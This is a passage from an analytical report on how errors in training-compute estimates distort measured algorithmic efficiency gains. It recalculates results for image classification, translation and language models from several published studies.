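*EngGPT2*, the report on an Italian company's language model, shows how a developer applies the EU rules. The company added up four training stages, with measured utilization falling from 21 percent in pre-training to 8 percent in a later stage, and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A rough count is possible too, because the model has about 3.2 billion active parameters and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens:

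6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The company's total is 19 percent higher, and part of the difference probably comes from the comparisons between tokens, which the rule leaves out. Neither figure is close to 10^25, so even a tenfold error wouldn't have changed the model's legal status.

### Extracting the details automatically

Software can now collect some of the inputs from papers. Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the number format of training runs, with an error rate of 4 percent on 192 test cases. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the type and number of GPUs in 13,921 papers from three language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

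The software's results were checked against 400 hand-annotated papers. When both the GPU type and the number had to be right, 86.5 percent of the entries it extracted were correct, and it found 89.4 percent of the entries it should have found. Two human annotators who read the same 120 papers agreed on the GPU type in 91 percent of cases and on the number in 87.5 percent.

Missing information was a bigger obstacle than extraction errors. Only 38.5 percent of the papers gave both a recognizable GPU type and the number of GPUs, though the share rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025. Chen and colleagues also didn't collect training times, so total training compute can't be calculated from their data. They multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak 16-bit speed, regardless of the number format used in training. For a V100 running in FP32, that overstates the available speed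 by a factor of eight. This is acceptable for their purpose of comparing the hardware available to different researchers. Estimating training compute would still require the training time and utilization, or enough information about the network and data to count the operations.

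## What the errors do to measured efficiency gains

An error in training compute changes a measured efficiency gain only if it affects the older and the newer model differently. The 44-fold gain in image classification is fairly safe by this test. Hernandez and Brown got it by comparing AlexNet with EfficientNet-b0, a small Google network from 2019 that reached the same accuracy in four epochs:

(90 × 0.77 × 10^9) / (4 × 0.39 × 10^9) ≈ 44

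The number of images per epoch and the factor of three for the backward pass also appear in both totals, so they cancel in their ratio. Counting a multiply-add as one operation halves both totals, so that cancels too.

An error in AlexNet's total alone would not cancel out of the ratio. A 44-fold gain over seven years means that the compute requirement halved every 84 / log₂(44) ≈ 15 months (the paper gives 16 months). The gain would be 88-fold and the halving time 13 months if AlexNet had used twice as much compute, or 22-fold and 19 months if it had used half as much.

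The published result contains a small error of this kind. Its 0.77 billion for AlexNet probably counts the fully connected layers twice, while its 0.39 billion for EfficientNet comes from that network's own paper. With 0.714 billion for AlexNet, the gain is 41-fold. Mixing sources can cause a larger error. Dividing AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP from OpenAI's 2018 analysis by EfficientNet's 6.0 × 10^15 from Hernandez and Brown gives a 78-fold gain, because only the first figure counts a multiply-add as two operations.

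### Epochs, schedules and thresholds

Most of the 44-fold gain comes from needing fewer epochs (a factor of 22.5), and only a factor of 2 comes from using less compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown point out that their AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, compared with 79.1 percent at the end. If the original developers had stopped at 62 epochs, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Uncertainty in EfficientNet's epoch count could instead raise the gain. If its developers checked accuracy only at the end of each epoch, the network could have passed the threshold at any time after the third, and the gain could be as high as 59-fold.

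The learning-rate schedule mattered even more for some of the networks in between. Hernandez and Brown switched every network except AlexNet to a gradually declining learning rate, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. Even with exact operation counts, the measured gain can be misleading if only one of the two networks had a schedule suited to early learning.

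The result also depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used a statistical model to estimate that the compute needed on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88 percent, since early networks would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach 88 percent. Hernandez and Brown found a much smaller difference in their own data, with halving times of 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months for a 50-layer ResNet's, but they tried only those two targets.

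"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplies the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018, and concludes that "effective compute" grew 7.5 million times. AlexNet's training compute is the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so correcting it in both places leaves the product unchanged.

### Recalculating the translation gains

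The translation results are less secure because Hernandez and Brown relied on earlier compute estimates instead of retraining the systems. For the Transformer's gain over the 2014 sequence-to-sequence system, they used the smaller, base version of the Transformer, which according to its developers matched the older system about 20 percent of the way through training:

(4.0 × 10^19) / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

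The numerator, five times OpenAI's hardware-time estimate for one network, covers the five-network ensemble and is about 3.6 times too high. The denominator, which assumes near-peak chip speeds, is about 3.5 times too high. The two errors almost cancel, and operation counts for both systems give nearly the same answer:

(1.1 × 10^19) / (0.20 × 9.5 × 10^17) ≈ 58

Correcting only one of the errors would have made the result less accurate. Replacing the Transformer's near-peak speed with 33 percent utilization, but leaving the numerator unchanged, would raise the gain to about 180-fold.

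The number of networks in the 2014 system makes a bigger difference. Counting one network instead of five gives a 12-fold gain, with the compute requirement halving every 10 months instead of every 6. That comparison is fair only if the Transformer had to match one network's score of 30.59, which it would presumably have reached before the 20 percent mark. If it had to match the ensemble's 34.81, the correct gain is 58-fold. Hernandez and Brown don't give the target score, but they use the ensemble's compute, so 34.81 seems likelier. Even then, some of the gain comes from replacing five networks with one rather than from a better architecture.

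For Google's 2016 system, GNMT, the published calculation uses the large Transformer:

(1.4 × 10^20) / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 9

(The accompanying note attributes the 68 percent to the base Transformer reaching the 2014 system's level. The same words appear in the previous calculation, so this is probably a copying error. If the note were right about the base model, the gain would be 62-fold.)

Here the errors don't cancel. The Transformer's total is 2.4 times too high, while GNMT's is about 14 times too high if the operation count is right. With operation counts, the gain is:

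(9.9 × 10^18) / (0.68 × 9.6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.5

| Totals used | Gain over the 2014 system | Gain over GNMT |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 61 | 9 |
| As published, but 33% utilization for the Transformer | 180 | 27 |
| Operation counts | 58 (five networks) or 12 (one) | 1.5 |

The 1.5-fold figure is uncertain, partly because it leaves out GNMT's reinforcement learning, which the comparison should include if the target was GNMT's higher score. The figure also depends on what Google counted as a step, and the less likely interpretation would raise the gain to 18-fold. Still, a ninefold gain within a year is hard to defend on this evidence.

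The chip time shows where the rest of the improvement could have come from. GNMT took 96 × 6 = 576 chip-days and the Transformer needed 0.68 × 28 ≈ 19, about 30 times fewer. The Transformer's chips had 3.4 times the peak speed, their utilization was about 5.9 times higher by the operation counts, and the number of operations was 1.5 times lower:

3.4 × 5.9 × 1.5 ≈ 30

Hernandez and Brown meant to leave utilization out of their measure, and they list it among the gains they don't account for. But they used chip time for both systems, so their measure includes the Transformer's higher utilization. It's reasonable to credit the Transformer for that higher utilization, because it can process all the words of a sentence at once during training.

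### Random errors and errors that drift

With only two models, the effect of an error depends on the time between them:

measured gain = true gain × (overestimate of older model ÷ overestimate of newer model)

A twofold error changed the 15-month halving time by only a few months because it was spread over seven years. If two models are a year apart and the true gain is twofold, the same error could make the gain appear fourfold or hide it.

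A study with many models can average out independent errors. Suppose 50 models appear at even intervals over seven years, and each compute estimate is off by a random factor between ½ and 2. The errors add an uncertainty of about 0.04 halvings per year (one standard error) to the slope of a trend line fitted to these estimates. That is about 5 percent of the AlexNet trend of 0.78 halvings per year. With 200 models, the added uncertainty would be half as large.

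More models don't help if the errors change steadily with time. Suppose every estimate comes from chip time at an assumed 33 percent utilization, but actual utilization rose from 10 percent in 2014 to 40 percent in 2020. The early totals would be 3.3 times too high and the late ones about 20 percent too low. Newer models would then appear to need less compute partly because their chips were busier. If T is the true halving time of the compute requirement and U the time in which utilization doubles, the measured halving time M follows from:

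1/M = 1/T + 1/U

Suppose utilization doubles every 36 months but the compute estimates treat it as constant. A true halving time of 12 months would then appear to be 9 months, no matter how many models the study included.

The 10 and 40 percent figures are invented, and reported utilization doesn't rise this smoothly. But hardware-time estimates were far too high for several models from 2014 to 2017 and slightly too low for Llama 2 70B, so these errors plausibly make progress look faster than it was. Researchers can introduce the same bias if they use hardware time mostly for older models and operation counts for newer ones.

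Random errors can also cause a bias when a study picks the most efficient model. Suppose 20 new models all needed as much compute as an older one, and the estimates for the new models are off by random factors between ½ and 2. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be a little over half the true value, so it will look as if efficiency had almost doubled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates its capability scale without using compute, so compute errors don't affect its scores, but its search for later models that needed less compute can still be biased in this way.

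### Two compute measures for the same benchmark

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected 1,058 papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to measure how much more compute deep learning needs for each improvement in performance. Many of the papers gave no details of compute, so the researchers ran two analyses. One used the number of operations in a single pass through the network. The other used the "hardware burden", which is the number of processors times their speed times the training time.

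For ImageNet, they assumed that compute grows as a power of performance, where performance is one divided by the error rate. The exponent was about 9 when compute was measured in operations per pass and about 14 when it was measured by hardware burden. Halving the error rate would therefore take about 2^9 = 512 times as many operations per pass, and about 2^14 ≈ 16,000 times the hardware burden.

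The two exponents may not really differ, because their confidence intervals overlap. The first is based on 51 models and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 13.9. The second is based on 13, and its published test statistics imply an interval of roughly 8 to 50. Neither measures training compute as defined here, since operations per pass leave out the number of images and epochs, and the hardware burden leaves out utilization. Thompson and colleagues also used FP32 speeds as their standard, which understates what newer chips can do in 16-bit formats.

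When a paper gave a network's parameter count but not its operation count, the operation count was estimated using a line fitted to networks for which both were available. This is risky for image networks. The 16-layer VGG has 2.3 times as many parameters as AlexNet but takes 21 times as many multiply-adds.

The choice of measure greatly affects their forecasts. They estimated that lowering the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would take about 10^5 times more compute. That matches the hardware exponent of 14, since (11.5/5)^14 ≈ 116,000. An exponent of 9 would give about 1,800.

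### How studies of many models fill in compute

Most studies of algorithmic progress measure it indirectly. They estimate how much of the improvement in performance more compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labor and capital. A study that overestimates the growth in compute will therefore underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

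Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a model to an extended dataset of 124 ImageNet networks and found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. They mainly counted operations, but where they had to use GPU time and couldn't determine the utilization, they often assumed 30 percent, regardless of the year. They suggest that they found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown partly because their method has the advantage of also capturing improvements in GPU software. This effect is the drifting error from the example above, and it can only occur in the totals based on GPU time, because faster software doesn't change an operation count.

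Random errors have a further effect in these models. Because compute is one of the explanatory variables, noise in it makes performance look less dependent on compute than it is, and the model tends to credit the passage of time instead. The effect is small if the models differ widely in compute. In the language-model data of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, about 80 percent of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. With that much spread, random errors of up to a factor of two would weaken the measured effect of compute by about 1 percent. Errors as large as Epoch AI's "Likely" grade allows would weaken it by about 13 percent. (Both figures would be somewhat higher after allowing for the year, since newer models tend to use more compute.)

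#### Unknown epochs in language models

Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months for language models between 2012 and 2023. They avoided assumptions about utilization by fitting parameter count and training data separately, then combining the two using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. In their main analysis, however, "data" means dataset size, so a model trained for 100 epochs counts the same as one trained for one.

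They tested this choice by using the number of tokens processed instead. The number of epochs was unknown for about 90 of their 231 models, so they either dropped those models or assumed one epoch. They also tried a version in which repeated data counts for less:

| Measure of data | Models with unknown epochs | Halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Kept | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 |
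| Tokens processed | Dropped | 3.5 | 1.4–20.9 |
| Tokens processed | One epoch assumed | 9.1 | 4.8–16.9 |
| Tokens, repeats count for less | Dropped | 5.7 | 1.7–28.0 |
| Tokens, repeats count for less | One epoch assumed | 9.2 | 4.8–18.1 |

The central estimate of the halving time changes by a factor of 2.6 depending on how Ho and colleagues treat missing epoch counts, although the intervals overlap and they consider the results broadly consistent. Assuming one epoch probably introduces an error that drifts over time, because the assumption suits recent models better than older ones. For GPT-2, it would make the total 11 to 43 times too low. Underestimating the totals for older models makes progress look slower, which fits the longer halving times in the rows that assume one epoch. Dropping the models with missing counts removes that error but discards more than a third of the data, so the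 resulting 3.5 months isn't a better estimate.

Ho and colleagues make the same distinction between noise and bias when they discuss inconsistent test scores. They expect most of the inconsistencies to act as noise, but note that a change in how models split text into tokens may exaggerate progress around the time of GPT-1.

#### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It includes only non-Chinese models that have a compute estimate. It finds that algorithms became about 3.5 times more efficient per year, with an interval from 1.9 to 37. If the compute estimates understated each year's growth by a factor of 1.2, the true figure would be 2.9, a small change compared with that interval.

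Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, calculated compute for 809 language models with the six-FLOP rule. They found that progress shared across developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their first period, which began in late 2022, and their last, which ended in early 2025. On a mathematics test the reduction was 11-fold. They also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models, after allowing for developer and release date. Errors in the compute figures would contribute to that difference, but random errors of up to a factor of two would by themselves produce only a threefold difference.

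The search for the smallest models that reach a fixed score is more sensitive to errors. For one low threshold, the required compute fell 50-fold among major developers, but almost 8,000-fold when the search included small developers. Some small developers may really have been that efficient, but a single underestimated compute total can also set the record in this kind of search.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If so, estimates of progress from data that don't record algorithm quality are biased even if every compute figure is exact.

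Retraining old and new designs under the same conditions avoids both problems, but the measured gain then depends on the size of the experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a total gain of only about 7.9-fold over LSTMs at the performance of a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend of Ho and colleagues over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though they caution that they never observed it directly. According to the experiments, the gains grow with scale, and at 2023 levels of compute the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured improvement in logarithmic terms.
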